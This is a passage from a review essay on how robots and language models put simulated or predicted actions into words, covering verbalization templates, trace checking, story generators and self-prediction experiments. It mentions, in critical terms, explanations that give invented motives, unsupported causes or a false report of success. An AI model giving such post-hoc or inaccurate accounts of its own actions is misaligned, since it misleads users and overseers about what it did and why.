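| 21 s | Robot calls her daughter | The controller |

Even this table leaves out a lot. The e-puck's simulator uses ten steps per second, so 21 seconds produce about 210 rows of positions and wheel speeds. To turn those rows into a sentence, the robot has to choose which events to keep, merge small movements into actions, put the actions in order, and name causes and goals. It also has to make clear that these events have not happened.

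### How much to tell

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, worked on a robot that escorts visitors and carries things around three connected university buildings. A researcher looking for a fault wants to hear much more about a trip than an office worker who wonders why the robot was late. They therefore gave the robot a "verbalization space" with three settings:

- Abstraction is the vocabulary. At the lowest of four levels the robot gives map coordinates. The next level uses angles, distances and times, the one above it left and right turns, and the highest the names of rooms and corridors.
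- Locality is the part of the route to describe, which can be all of it, one building or floor, or the area around a landmark.
- Specificity is the amount of detail. The robot can give one statement for the whole route, one for each floor, or one for each stretch.

This makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways to describe a trip. The program labels the route in the chosen vocabulary, selects the part the user asked about, and divides it into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then". For a trip from the third floor to the seventh, the detailed version with room names has seven steps and mentions a corridor, an elevator and a kitchen. Someone who only wants to know how far the robot went on the seventh floor hears, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

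Rosenthal and colleagues tried all 36 combinations of settings on 24 routes. The detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the briefest averaged 10 to 18. The settings therefore change the length as intended, but the test included no listeners.

*PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from routes to plans of any kind. The program also merges consecutive actions. If a robot drives from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, PlanVerb can report one trip from A to D, with or without the stops in between. If the robot picks up three objects in a row, one sentence covers them all.

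Merging simulated steps into one statement can remove details the listener needs. "I would come to you" summarizes eight seconds of driving well, but if the robot has to go through the hall, the user can't tell from this summary that a closed hall door would stop the robot.

### Order, causes and goals

The obvious order for narrating a run is chronological, but this becomes confusing when two robots work at once and their actions alternate, so PlanVerb separates the plan by robot when it summarises. If a user asks what an agent would do if they fell, the answer could also start at the end, with "I'd call your daughter if you didn't answer", because the call is probably what the user most wants to know.

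PlanVerb adds a fourth setting, called explanation, which uses the causal links in a plan to describe causes and goals. Two actions are linked if the earlier one brings about something the later one requires. For example, picking up a letter makes it possible to deliver it. At the lowest of five levels, the program mentions no links. Higher levels add the action that a step directly enables, then later actions and the goals. In one example, a robot called Tomo goes to the kitchen counter "so Tomo can leave the paper" there. To produce such sentences, the program needs someone to write a verb, a subject and suitable prepositions next to each action in the planning model.

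Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two descriptions of the same office plan and asked why certain actions were in it. With a step-by-step description that gave no reasons, about half answered correctly, and 20% to 40% said they didn't know. With a summary that included reasons, more than 80% answered correctly and almost nobody said they didn't know. The summary was also shorter, which may explain part of the improvement. It stated the reasons the questions asked for, so the survey mostly tested whether people could find them in the text.

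A causal link explains what an action is for. For example, the care robot could say that it would come over to ask whether the user was hurt. The link doesn't explain why the robot would ask first instead of phoning immediately.

### Reasons from the controller

A program called WHY takes its reasons from the decision itself. Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, built it for a controller that chooses a robot's next turn or forward move by something like a vote. A few fixed rules come first, such as not driving into walls. If they don't settle the matter, eleven small procedures called Advisors each rate the remaining actions from 0 to 10, and the action with the highest total wins. The paper's worked example has four Advisors and four actions:

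| Advisor's aim | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Go somewhere new | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

Action 4, a long move forward, wins. Listing every rating would be tedious, so WHY calculates how far each Advisor's rating of the winner stands out from its other ratings:

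support = (rating of the chosen action − Advisor's average rating) ÷ standard deviation of its ratings

The target Advisor's support is 1.49. The obstacle Advisor also gave action 4 a 10, but its support is only 0.71 because it scored actions 2 and 3 almost as high. WHY leaves out Advisors with support between −0.75 and 0.75, so the robot explains that it moved forward "because I want to get close to our target", even though it didn't want to go somewhere it had already been.

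This selection is sensible because action 3 would have beaten action 4 by 20 to 12 without the target Advisor, and the two actions would have tied without the obstacle Advisor.

Because these ratings decided the move, there is good reason to think the answer is faithful. Korpan and colleagues also suggest running WHY alongside a different controller and explaining that controller's choice with the Advisors that would have supported it. That explanation would be a post-hoc rationale, since the Advisors would have had no part in the choice.

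WHY can also answer what-if questions. It rates the actions for the described situation and begins its answer with "I would" instead of "I decided to". Each answer covers a single move, so to answer a question about a fall, the controller would still have to simulate the whole episode.

Korpan and colleagues tested WHY on a simulated robot that travelled to 230 destinations on a large office floor. WHY took less than 3 milliseconds per explanation and produced about 156,000 different explanations, at roughly a US sixth-grade reading level. They left testing the explanations with people for later.

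### Marking what is predicted and uncertain

Rosenthal and colleagues did not distinguish between a route the robot had taken and one it had only planned. Their templates are in the past tense, so after a simulated run the robot would describe an imaginary trip as a real one. PlanVerb can use the past, present or future tense, but a what-if answer needs "would". When a user asks what the robot would do after a fall, "I will call your daughter" is wrong because the fall may never happen.

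The robot should also separate its predictions from its assumptions. The user's silence is an assumption, so the robot could begin with "Suppose you fell and couldn't answer me." Otherwise, the user might think the robot had predicted that she would be unconscious.

WHY expresses doubt by translating numbers into phrases such as "I'm not sure about my decision". Part of its confidence score is meant to measure how far the Advisors agree:

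G = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the action's total rating divided by the highest possible total. In the example, p is 22 ÷ 40 = 0.55 and G is about 0.5, the maximum, which WHY translates as "My reasons conflict." But G depends only on the total, so if all four Advisors rated an action 5, p and G would both be 0.5 and the robot would report a conflict even though the Advisors agreed perfectly. In the test, the robot was "not sure" about 55% of the decisions its Advisors made and "really sure" about 2%.

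The user needs to know how likely the prediction is to come true, and repeated simulations are a better guide to that than even an improved measure of agreement, which would only describe how close the vote was. If the robot calls her daughter in every run in which she is silent, it can say "I would call". If it calls in only some of them, it should say "I might", and preferably explain what makes the difference. If its arrival time varies between 7 and 12 seconds, "about ten seconds" conveys the uncertainty better than "9 seconds".

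### The fall at three lengths

The trace at the start of this section could produce any of these narratives:

- Short: "I would call your daughter."
- Medium: "I would come and ask if you were hurt. If you didn't answer, I would call your daughter."
- Long: "I would set off after about a second and reach you about 9 seconds after your fall. I would ask if you were hurt and wait 10 seconds. If you hadn't answered by then, I would call your daughter, about 21 seconds after your fall."

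The user may have further questions, and the length determines which of them she can answer for herself:

| Question | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if nobody else was at home? | Robot calls her daughter | Robot calls her daughter | Robot calls her daughter |
| What if I couldn't speak? | Unclear | Robot calls her daughter | Robot calls her daughter |
| What if I needed 15 seconds to answer? | Unclear | Unclear | Robot has already called |
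| What if I said I was fine? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| What if the door was shut? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The short version could make her think that the robot calls her daughter after every fall. The medium and long versions suggest that it wouldn't call if she answered, but nothing in the trace supports this, because she is silent throughout the run. To find out, the robot has to simulate the fall again with her answering, or look up the rule in its controller. It also needs a new simulation for the shut door.

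The robot doesn't have to choose the perfect length the first time. It can give the medium answer and keep the trace, then look up the times if she asks how long all this would take.

### A model that learns to narrate

In *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023) trained one neural network, built around a small language model, to describe a virtual robot's household chores without templates. From the robot's camera images of an episode, the network learned to write a one-sentence summary and a longer list of actions. It also learned to answer questions such as "Did you slice the apple?" and "What did you do just after you put the knife in the fridge?"

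In rooms the agent knew from training, 85% of its long summaries matched the correct list word for word, compared with only 47.5% in new rooms. About 95% of the individual words in the new rooms were right, but one wrong word makes a whole summary count as a mismatch. A few of the mismatches were harmless, such as "go to the counter" instead of "go to the apple" when the apple was on the counter.

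Most real errors involved objects. In one episode, the network misidentified a book as a pen in both summaries and in its answer to a question. A user who checked the summary by asking about the object would have received the same wrong answer.

The researchers also asked about 100 things the robot had never done. For household tasks such as watering the plants, the network wrongly answered "yes" 14% to 17% of the time. For stranger questions, such as whether it had fallen in love, it did so 24% to 36% of the time.

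Learning to summarize and answer questions together helped the network. When the researchers left certain objects out of the summary training but kept them in the questions, 52% of its long summaries involving those objects in familiar rooms were still correct, compared with none when it was trained without the questions. Only questions about what came just before or after an action had this effect.

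A robot that narrates a run from a conventional simulator can avoid many of these object errors, since it doesn't have to recognise anything in images.

### Templates and language models

A template can use only what is in the trace, but its wording can still be wrong. One of Rosenthal and colleagues' templates picks "visited" or "passed" at random to avoid repetition, so a robot that drove past the kitchen might report that it visited the kitchen. Template text can also be very long. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) compared 18 runs of a task in which a robot and a person inspected computer parts. At full detail, the template text comparing two runs averaged 1,789 words, which takes about 12 minutes to listen to.

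A language model rewrote these texts in 132 words on average, or less than a minute of speech. It could also shorten them on request, which a template can do only if somebody has planned for it. But producing an explanation took 10 to 20 seconds, a long pause in a conversation.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested whether the meaning survived by comparing how often each word occurred in the two texts. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "X costs 0 and Y costs 3" from "X costs 3 and Y costs 0". It also doesn't count omissions. In the paper's own example, the model was asked for a shorter version and said that one run was typical but left out that the other was not.

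Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, measured invention more directly, though with people's data instead of robots'. They gave three language models records of students' sleep, movement and mood and asked them to explain unusual days. A rubric of 16 items then identified claims that went beyond the evidence, in a total of 14,922 explanations. These are the average shares of items marked as faults in each category, across three sets of data:

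| Type of fault | Share of items marked |
|---|---|
| Causes the data didn't support | 30–39% |
| Too much confidence | 23–26% |
| Unsupported claims about a psychological state or condition | 17–22% |
| Ignoring gaps in the data | 2–4% |
| Wrong order or timing | Almost none |

Telling the models to stay within the evidence reduced the overall score by 37% to 42%. Giving them more data did not reliably help, and sometimes only gave them more material for a plausible story. The three models were small, so the best current models may well do better.

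If robots' traces have a similar effect, a language model will usually get the order of events right and is most likely to make mistakes when explaining why they happened. Unlike the students' phones, which couldn't record why someone slept badly, a robot can record which rule or rating led to an action and give that to the language model along with the events.

### Checking a narrative against its trace

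A comparison with the trace can't reveal errors in the simulation, but it can catch a narrator that adds or drops something. Suppose a language model describes the fall like this: "I'd set off almost at once and ask if you were hurt. After ten seconds without an answer, I'd think you were unconscious and call your daughter, who would come round." A program can split this into single claims and look for each one in the trace:

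| Claim | Evidence in the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sets off almost at once | Sets off at 1 s | Supported |
| Asks if she is hurt | Asks at 10 s | Supported |
| Waits ten seconds | 20 s − 10 s | Supported |
| Thinks she is unconscious | None | Invented |
| Calls her daughter | Calls at 21 s | Supported |
| Daughter comes round | None, as the run ends at 21 s | Invented |

To find omissions, the program checks whether each event in the trace appears in the narrative. The narrative leaves out the robot's arrival at 9 seconds, which does no harm, but it should fail the check if the call is missing. Somebody has to decide beforehand which events the robot must always mention, such as calls, long waits and failures.

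The outcome should be checked separately against the final state in the trace, which is better evidence of success than the model's own report. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that language models controlling robots sometimes mistake failure for success.

The numbers in an explanation are easy to check. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an audit for explanations of predictions about students. Every number in the text must be traceable to the original calculation, and the figures must add up. When preparing training examples, the researchers repair any explanation that fails.

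A program can check the order of events just as strictly if the narrative is also available in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the robot calls only after it has asked". The program tests each formula against every line of a trace. *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) uses language models to summarise robots' runs in both temporal logic and words.

Causes are harder to check, since a list of events can't establish that the robot called *because* she didn't answer. The checker needs the controller's rule, recorded ratings like those of WHY's Advisors, or a second run in which she answers and the robot doesn't call.

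Splitting a narrative into claims also requires a language model, which may misread a sentence. It would be safer for the narrator to cite the relevant lines of the trace with each sentence as it writes. The robot could then send back any sentence that its cited lines don't support, and use a template if the second attempt also fails.

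## What does AI story generation contribute?

Programs were simulating imaginary events and putting them into words decades before Winfield proposed that robots do so. The best-known early one, TALE-SPIN, made up fables about animals. James Meehan wrote it in 1975 and 1976 as a doctoral student at Yale. Wardrip-Fruin reports in *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (2006) that the original code seems to be lost. Some of the stories survive, and the ones that went wrong are the most instructive for anyone who wants a robot to describe an imaginary fall.

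### Animals with plans

TALE-SPIN gave a character a problem, simulated the character's attempts to solve it, and reported what happened. In one story, Joe Bear is hungry and wants honey. He doesn't know where to find any, so he decides to walk to his friend Irving Bird's tree and ask him. The simulation contains the reason for each step. Joe walks to the tree to talk to Irving, and he talks to Irving to find out where the honey is.

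In *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN*, Dehn distinguishes three things TALE-SPIN simulated. Characters acted on their goals, so a hungry bear looked for food. Their relationships affected how they asked for help, so Joe could ask a friend for a favour outright but had to offer a less friendly acquaintance something in return, such as a worm. Physical events had consequences, so a worm no longer existed once Irving ate it.

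Meehan pinned the failures, which he called "mis-spun tales", to the corridor walls to amuse his colleagues. Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012) reprints several. In one, a thirsty ant called Henry walks to the river, where his friend Bill Bird is sitting. Henry slips, falls in, can't call for help and drowns. Bill does nothing, presumably because the characters helped each other only when asked. In *Off the Beaten Plot*, Montfort and Kusnick quote another version, which ends "Gravity drowned." Meehan had implemented gravity as a character, so it presumably fell into the river with the ant and couldn't get out.

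A comment under Wardrip-Fruin's post describes a similar failure in a later reimplementation. The police want to know where a family has hidden some drugs, and they can beat people up for information. The programmer had left out the precondition that the police must believe the person knows the answer. Nobody in the family knew, so the police beat up every one of them.

Absurd events like these reveal what is missing from the simulated world, which is why Meehan valued the program as a testbed. He recalls that the most interesting part was adding new rules and watching what happened, because he couldn't predict how they would interact.

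An engineer could read a care robot's stories in the same way. If a robot answered the question about a fall with "I would stay in the kitchen until you called me", the simulation might lack a rule for noticing falls. But the real robot might also be unable to notice them. The absurd story would then be correct, and the engineer would have to repair the robot, whereas Meehan could always repair a bad story by changing the simulated world.

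Some gaps also produce runs that seem sensible, as when the simulated robot took milk from the fridge without checking that it could see the carton. A bird that lets its friend drown looks wrong to anyone, but most users don't know enough about robots to notice a missing step in grasping a carton.

### What the author wants

Some of TALE-SPIN's stories contained no errors but still failed as stories. In Aesop's fable, a fox flatters a crow into singing to make it drop the cheese from its beak. In one of Meehan's versions, the crow notices that it is holding cheese, becomes hungry and eats it. The fox walks over, and the story ends. Eating the cheese is reasonable for a hungry crow, but it leaves no story to tell.

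The comment about the police also discusses this problem. Its writer says that characters who just pursue their own goals usually produce "a problem-solving trace" without the overall structure of a narrative. Someone who asks a robot what it would do wants such a trace, even if it is dull. People building story generators wanted better stories, so they gave their programs an author's goals as well as the characters'.

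Dehn argued in 1981 that authors often develop the world of a story as "post hoc justification" for events they have already chosen. One example is Princess Leia and Han Solo's visit to Lando in *The Empire Strikes Back*. A viewer would say that they needed somewhere to hide while they repaired their ship, and that Lando was an old friend of Solo's. Dehn's explanation is that the author wanted Solo out of action for a while, so that Luke Skywalker could be the hero and eventually rescue him. A simulation would have had to include Lando, his friendship with Solo and his dishonesty from the beginning, with no guarantee that events would lead to him, whereas an author can invent him when the plot requires it.

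Both answers about Lando are good, because one is about the characters and the other is about the person who made them up. A robot's explanation becomes misleading when it gives the first kind of answer but the second kind is true. Suppose a manufacturer programs a care robot to stay in the kitchen at night to save its battery. If the robot says it stayed there to avoid waking the user, it gives a character's motive for a decision the manufacturer made for another reason.

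Later programs pursued the author's goals in different ways:

- UNIVERSE, by Michael Lebowitz, planned episodes of a soap opera. A human author specified how an episode should end, and the program looked for actions by the characters that would lead there. Grand Text Auto (2008) notes that its stories were meant to go on for ever, like a television serial.
- MINSTREL, which Turner and Dyer (1985), in *Thematic Knowledge, Episodic Memory and Analogy in MINSTREL, a Story Invention System*, introduced, wrote tales about King Arthur's knights. It made new stories by adapting ones it had in memory.
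- The Oz project at Carnegie Mellon University kept independent simulated characters but added a "drama manager", which steered them towards a more interesting performance.

### A motive for every action

When an author fixes a story's ending, the characters may do whatever that ending requires. Riedl and Young give an example in *Narrative Planning* (2014, first published in 2010). An author wants a story about a king, a knight and a princess that ends with the king dead and the princess locked in a tower. An ordinary planner might have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in, which reaches the ending, but no reader would understand why she did it.

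In a better version, the princess and the knight fall in love. The king proposes to her, she refuses, he locks her in the tower, and the knight kills him. No character wants all of this to happen. The king doesn't want to die and the princess doesn't want to be locked up, but each character acts for an understandable reason.

Riedl and Young wrote a planner that looks for stories of this kind. A finished plan has to meet two conditions:

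1. Carrying out the actions from the starting state brings about the author's ending.
2. Every deliberate action belongs to a "frame of commitment", which consists of a character, a goal, and the actions by which the character achieves that goal. An earlier event, or the starting state, must give the character the goal.

Accidents and forces of nature are exempt from the second condition. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025), which tests language models on narrative planning, defines an intentional plan in much the same way.

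In Riedl and Young's main example, loosely based on *Aladdin*, the story ends with King Jafar married to Jasmine and the genie dead. The planner works backwards from this ending. Jasmine has to love Jafar to marry him, so the genie casts a spell on her. The genie has to be out of its lamp to do that, so somebody has to fetch the lamp. An ordinary planner stops once these actions fit together, but Riedl and Young's planner must also find a reason for each one. So it has Jafar fall in love with Jasmine and order Aladdin, who is loyal to him, to get the lamp.

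The planner has Aladdin kill the genie because the author's ending requires the genie's death. It then gives Aladdin a motive by adding an event in which the genie appears threatening to him. Adding a motive afterward is good technique in fiction, but a robot that did the same with its own actions would produce a post-hoc rationale rather than an explanation.

There are usually many motives to choose from. A wedding has six effects in this planning model, including that the groom is no longer single. The bride and the groom can each want any one of the six, or none, which makes 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of motives. The wedding can take place at the castle or in the mountains, so the planner has 49 × 2 = 98 ways to add this one action. To make the search manageable, Riedl and Young listed suitable goals for each character, which discouraged stories in which, for example, Jafar wants Jasmine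 dead. The search still took about 12 hours, most of which the computer spent freeing up memory. Without the list, the computer ran out of memory before the planner found a story.

Riedl and Young then tested whether readers understood the characters better. They gave 32 computer science students either this story or one with the same ending by an ordinary planner. The students rated possible answers to questions such as "Why did Aladdin slay the dragon?" from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). A psychological model of how readers answer questions had already classified each answer as good or poor.

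| Average rating | Story with motives | Story by an ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 3.20 | 2.99 |
| Poor answers | 1.19 | 1.30 |

Both differences were in the expected direction, but they were small, and only the one for poor answers was statistically significant. The story with motives was also longer and stated many of them outright, as in "Aladdin wants the genie to die." The most useful finding for robotics may be the incidental one that readers of the ordinary planner's story tended to accept a motive unless the story ruled it out. If a robot reports only its movements, to avoid claiming motives it doesn't have, its user will therefore probably supply some.

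The planner also discards any plan that contains a failure, so its characters achieve every goal they adopt. This matters for a question about a fall, because the planner couldn't produce a story in which a robot tries to reach someone and finds the door shut.

### What happens and how it is told

Riedl and Young borrow two terms from literary theory to distinguish a story's events from their telling. The *fabula* is everything that happens in the story's world, in order, and the *sjuzet* is the part that the narrator presents. A detective novel may begin with the discovery of the body and reveal the murder in the last chapter, but the murder still comes before the discovery in the fabula.

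A robot's trace corresponds to the fabula, the events of a story, and its narrative corresponds to the sjuzet, the way those events are told. A robot can leave out wheel speeds or mention the phone call first without changing what happened in the simulation, whereas a novelist can also change the events. Riedl and Young plan the events first and leave the telling to a separate program, but they suspect that effects such as suspense would require planning both together. Once the telling can influence the events, the events are no longer evidence of what any character would have done.

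*StoryBox* (Chen, Pan and Li, 2025) at first keeps the simulation separate from the storytelling. Language models play the characters in a simulated world. Each character has a personality, a daily plan and an hourly schedule, and can move, talk or do nothing. The program logs every event with its time, place and participants, along with a longer description that can include what the character felt and its "possible motivations".

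A "Storyteller Agent" then turns the log into fiction:

1. It summarises what each character did on each day.
2. It chooses a type of story, such as a mystery or a romance, and then a title.
3. It decides on themes, chapters, conflicts and major plot points.
4. It searches the log for events that suit each chapter and writes the chapters one by one.

StoryBox's stories average about 12,000 words. Chen and colleagues had 78 people compare them in pairs with stories that other methods produced from the same premises. The participants judged plot, creativity, character development, language, conflict and overall quality. StoryBox came first on all six, and a language model acting as judge also ranked it first. Some of the comparison methods were weak, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote only about 1,000 words when asked directly for a story.

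In other experiments, Chen and colleagues varied the simulated time from one day to thirty and kept the length of the stories the same. Longer simulations improved character development and conflict but made little difference to plot, creativity or language. Much of what readers liked therefore did not depend on having more simulated events. The researchers attribute plot, creativity and language largely to the storyteller and the language model itself.

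The researchers also made the characters abandon their plans or start conflicts at random, because predictable characters would be dull. Removing this feature lowered quality more than removing either of the other two components they tested. A robot could make its answers livelier in the same way, but it would then describe itself as misbehaving more often than it does.

None of the six criteria measured whether a story matched the log. The researchers did measure whether characters behaved consistently with their personalities, but a story can pass that test and still contain events that never occurred in the simulation. This hardly matters for fiction, but an explanation could score highly on all six criteria and still be entirely false.

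In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), which continues the lives of characters from classic novels, the storyteller intervenes earlier. A "world model" chooses the characters and location for each scene, writes the situation and decides who speaks next. A "character agent" writes a motivation for each character before the character acts. This motivation is closer to a reason for acting than Aladdin's fear of the genie. But the world model also directs the story, which a care robot's simulator must not do, because it could then always arrange for the door to be open.

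### Robots that tell each other stories

In the blog post *When robots start telling each other stories…* (Robohub, 2013), Winfield recalls the psychologist Richard Gregory telling him that he would "really be onto something" when his robots told each other stories. Winfield suggested that simple robots could remember everything that had happened to them and exchange fragments of their life stories. The consequence engine later made it possible for their stories to include actions they had tested in simulation but not carried out.

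Winfield and Blackmore call such robots Storybots. Robot A simulates a left turn, finds that it would hit the wall, and doesn't turn. It says aloud, "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall." Robot B, of the same type, recognises the words and converts them back into an action. It then simulates and evaluates this action as usual, in place of one its own engine would have generated.

Only the internal simulator had worked on real robots. In 2022, Winfield and Blackmore wrote that they had "theorized" the storytelling and were preparing experiments. They chose NAO robots for the storytelling because these already have microphones, loudspeakers and software for recognising and producing speech.

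In his 2018 paper, Winfield calls a story fictional if it is about something that hasn't happened, and historical otherwise. "If I had turned left I would have collided with a wall" is fictional, and "I turned right and reached my goal" is historical. By this definition, a careful prediction of what a robot would do if its user fell is as fictional as Henry Ant's drowning. But the user might really fall, and that would show whether the robot's story was right.

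Many explanations combine historical and fictional events. In "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you", the turn is historical and the bump is fictional, so someone has to run a simulation to check whether the bump would have happened without the turn.

A listening robot could do that. If B's simulation showed no collision, something would be wrong with the story or with B's understanding of it. B might have misheard "left", or A might not know that somebody had moved the wall. B might also have simulated A's left turn from its own position in the middle of the room, where there is no wall to hit. To check the story, B needs to know where A was, just as the care robot needs to know where the user falls.

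Agreement would be weaker evidence, because two robots of the same type can make the same mistake. A listener with a different simulator would be better for checking the physics, but a listener with the same controller is ideal for checking A's choices. If A said it would phone the user's daughter, B could simulate the same fall and see whether it would also choose to phone her.

By simulating a historical story, B could find out only whether the events were possible. It might confirm that a robot can turn right and reach the goal from a certain place, but not that A did so. For that, B would need A's records or a witness.

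Winfield and Blackmore want the robots to mishear each other occasionally because they are studying how culture evolves, and stories can't evolve if every retelling is perfect. They planned to adjust the robots' volume and microphones to get a suitable number of errors. They also suggest several ways for a robot to choose which story to tell. It could choose at random, prefer stories from robots whose stories others often repeat, or run all the stories it has heard and pick the most dangerous. The last method would spread warnings quickly, but a listener who heard only those stories would overestimate how dangerous the world is.

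### Telling the user about the fall

Suppose the robot simulates the user falling while the bedroom door is shut. It sets off, stops at the door and phones the user's daughter, who doesn't answer. The simulation ends with the robot in the hall and the user on the floor. A storyteller could turn this into a better story: "I was so worried that I rushed to the bedroom. The door was shut, but I phoned your daughter, and she came straight over."

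The closed door explains why the robot phoned from the hall. Narrative plans contain causal links like this one, and the robot can test it by simulating the same fall with the door open. The robot can also mention an intention if its controller has a corresponding goal, such as reaching the user, but it has no such basis for saying that it was worried.

Storytellers also consider what the audience will infer. Riedl and Young's planner treats a story as unfinished until a reader could work out why each character acts. A robot could usefully check whether its user would draw a false conclusion from a true account. If it said only "I would phone your daughter", the user would probably assume that her daughter would answer.

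The daughter's arrival is the worst part of the storyteller's version because it is there to provide a happy ending. To answer a what-if question, the robot has to keep the starting situation fixed and accept whatever ending the simulation produces.

Working backwards from an ending could still help the robot decide which situations to simulate. An engineer could use a planner to find falls that end with the user still on the floor an hour later. It might return a fall with the door shut and the phone unanswered, a combination the user would be unlikely to ask about. The robot could then simulate that fall forwards, without aiming for a particular ending, and warn her if the result was as bad as the one the planner found.

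## Can a language model predict what it would do?

A language model that controls a care robot can answer "What would you do if I fell down?" without a simulator, a planning model or a trace. It might write, "I'd come over and check whether you were hurt."

The model could arrive at such an answer in three ways:

- Recall: Its training may have included statements about itself, such as its name, its maker or a rule that it always helps people who fall. It repeats what it learned.
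- Inference: It works out from the question what a helpful robot would probably do. Anyone else who read the question could do the same.
- Self-simulation: It runs the process that would choose its action in that situation and reports the result.

All three are self-prediction, but only self-simulation resembles Winfield's procedure. The wording of the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used, so researchers compare the model's predictions of its own behavior with those of an outsider who has the same information. If the model predicts itself better, it may have what they call privileged access, meaning information about itself that the outsider can't get.

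### Learning to predict oneself

Much of the debate concerns an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to suppose they had been given a prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and to name the second character of their response. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". For other prompts, models had to say whether they would give an even number or choose the option that made more money. The researchers asked about a property of the response because a model could reproduce the response itself by ignoring the word "suppose" and completing the sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers found the right answers by giving the models the original prompts separately.

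At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They tested it on new sets of prompts but asked about the same kinds of property. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The model might simply have learned from the examples what GPT-4o tends to say. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first:

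| Whose behaviour | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other did, so a difference in capability can't fully explain the gap. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o stopped getting better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

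The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This changed its answers to other prompts too. They gave it no examples of predictions about its new behaviour, but its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Early layers of the network might arrive at "Fuji" and later layers pick out its second letter, "u", before the model has written anything. The researchers didn't look inside the networks to check, but some of the failures fit this idea. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted whether their film review would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how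 long a response would be. A language model makes one pass through the network for each word or part of a word it writes. It can perhaps work out "Fuji" in one pass, but a film review takes hundreds, each of which depends on the words before it.

The advantage also disappeared for some short answers. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 76.5%. The training also didn't consistently improve the models' performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

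A response to a fall is more like the film review than "Fuji", because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Self-knowledge or family resemblance?

Llama may predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is so different from it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test must compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a very similar model. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

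They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also by asking it which was better. If a model has privileged access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that. Even a single model's answers agreed only weakly with its own probabilities. These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before training, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Binder and colleagues didn't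 compare their trained models with nearly identical ones, so the objection remains unanswered.

If a model's twin predicts the model's behavior as well as the model itself does, that is a problem for the claim that the model has privileged access, but much less of a problem for the claim that it simulates itself. In Gordon's version of simulation theory, people predict others by using themselves as stand-ins, so a model that simulates itself should also predict its twins well. The owner of a care robot wouldn't mind if another robot of the same type could answer just as accurately.

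In other cases, apparent self-knowledge is inference. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, had four models write a sentence and then label their own temperature as high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their labels were also no more accurate than those other models gave based on the same sentence.

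Newer evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are more useful for predicting that behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But the other models came from different families, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change a response. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a computer function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to make such predictions about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. To answer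 by self-simulation, a model would have to work out its responses to both prompts and compare them, which may be too much to do in one pass.

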